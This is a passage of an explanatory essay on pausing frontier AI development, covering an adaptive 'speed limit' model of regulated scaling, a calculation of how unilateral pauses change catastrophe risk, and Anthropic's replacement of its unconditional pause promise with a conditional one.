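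This pressure does not show that the moratorium is becoming permanent. Replacing a temporary ban with lasting rules is a normal way to end one, provided that developers can satisfy the rules. A better test will come in July 2027, when the year runs out. The time limit can't guarantee that the study will be finished by then, but if it is late, officials will have to choose openly between approving projects without it and extending the ban.

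We can also learn little from the moratorium about pausing frontier AI, because it restricts construction in only one state, for environmental reasons, and companies can still train more capable models elsewhere.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

A pause with a fixed end date may end before anyone has learned enough, while a pause that lasts until AI is proven safe may never end. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a third approach, an adjustable cap on scaling up that they call an adaptive speed limit. Under this approach, a pause is a period in which the cap does not rise, and ending it requires no separate decision to lift a ban.

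The regulator does not know what the firm has learned privately, so policies are judged by how well society does in the worst case. The firm may have learned nothing extra, and then no policy could do better than a regulator who ran the technology directly. No policy can therefore guarantee a better result than that regulator would achieve. The remaining step is to show that the cap never does worse than that regulator.

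If the firm always scales up to the cap, the result is the same as under direct control. If it stops short of the cap, stopping is also best for society. Suppose a unit of safe AI is worth 1 to both society and the firm, while a unit of dangerous AI is worth -1 to society but only -0.5 to the firm. Society should stop if the chance of danger is above 50 percent, but the firm will not want to stop until it is above 67 percent, by which point society should already have stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the result also holds over many periods, when a firm may hold back just to wait for more information.

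A rule can also fail because the government that made it later wants to change it. Suppose a regulator promised firms a bonus for scaling up as far as the cap allowed. A firm with private doubts might carry on for the bonus, so the regulator would later do better by withdrawing it. Firms that expected this would behave differently from the start. The speed limit avoids this problem because each period's cap is the one the regulator would choose anyway, given what it knows by then.

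Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider what happens if waiting lets people fix a danger as well as learn about it. In this version of their model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, but does so more slowly if firms have already scaled it up. The best cap changes, but a speed limit still gives the best guarantee.

The result does not rule out the endless delay Bostrom fears, because it assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society, not officials who personally benefit from waiting. Such officials could keep the cap low forever without breaking any promise. Even a well-meaning regulator would never raise the cap if it started out pessimistic and learned nothing, so an adaptive limit without research could amount to a ban.

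### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which had applied regardless of what its rivals did. Jared Kaplan said the company dropped it because stopping would not help while competitors continued.

The figures in *Agreements Have a Clock* show that Kaplan's argument depends on when the danger ends, although they concern countries instead of companies. If it ends when the first country finishes, a one-year pause by the leader alone cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, so Kaplan is badly wrong. Kaplan is nearly right if the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, because the same pause then cuts the probability only from 99 to 94 percent. The first case also requires a leader far enough ahead to pause for a year, and Bostrom puts the leading company's lead at a few months at most.

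Critics see the change as part of a pattern. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

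Anthropic has since taken the position that Favaro and Clark described, that it would pause if its rivals verifiably did too. A company is more likely to keep a conditional promise like this because keeping it does not mean losing ground to rivals. But the promise has no effect until someone can verify what the other developers are doing, whereas Anthropic's old promise could have taken effect immediately.

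Withdrawing the old promise may also make the new one harder to believe. Rivals asked to pause alongside Anthropic know that it has already dropped one commitment when the downsides of keeping it looked too great. They have good reason to demand inspections and a penalty for leaving the pause before they rely on another commitment.
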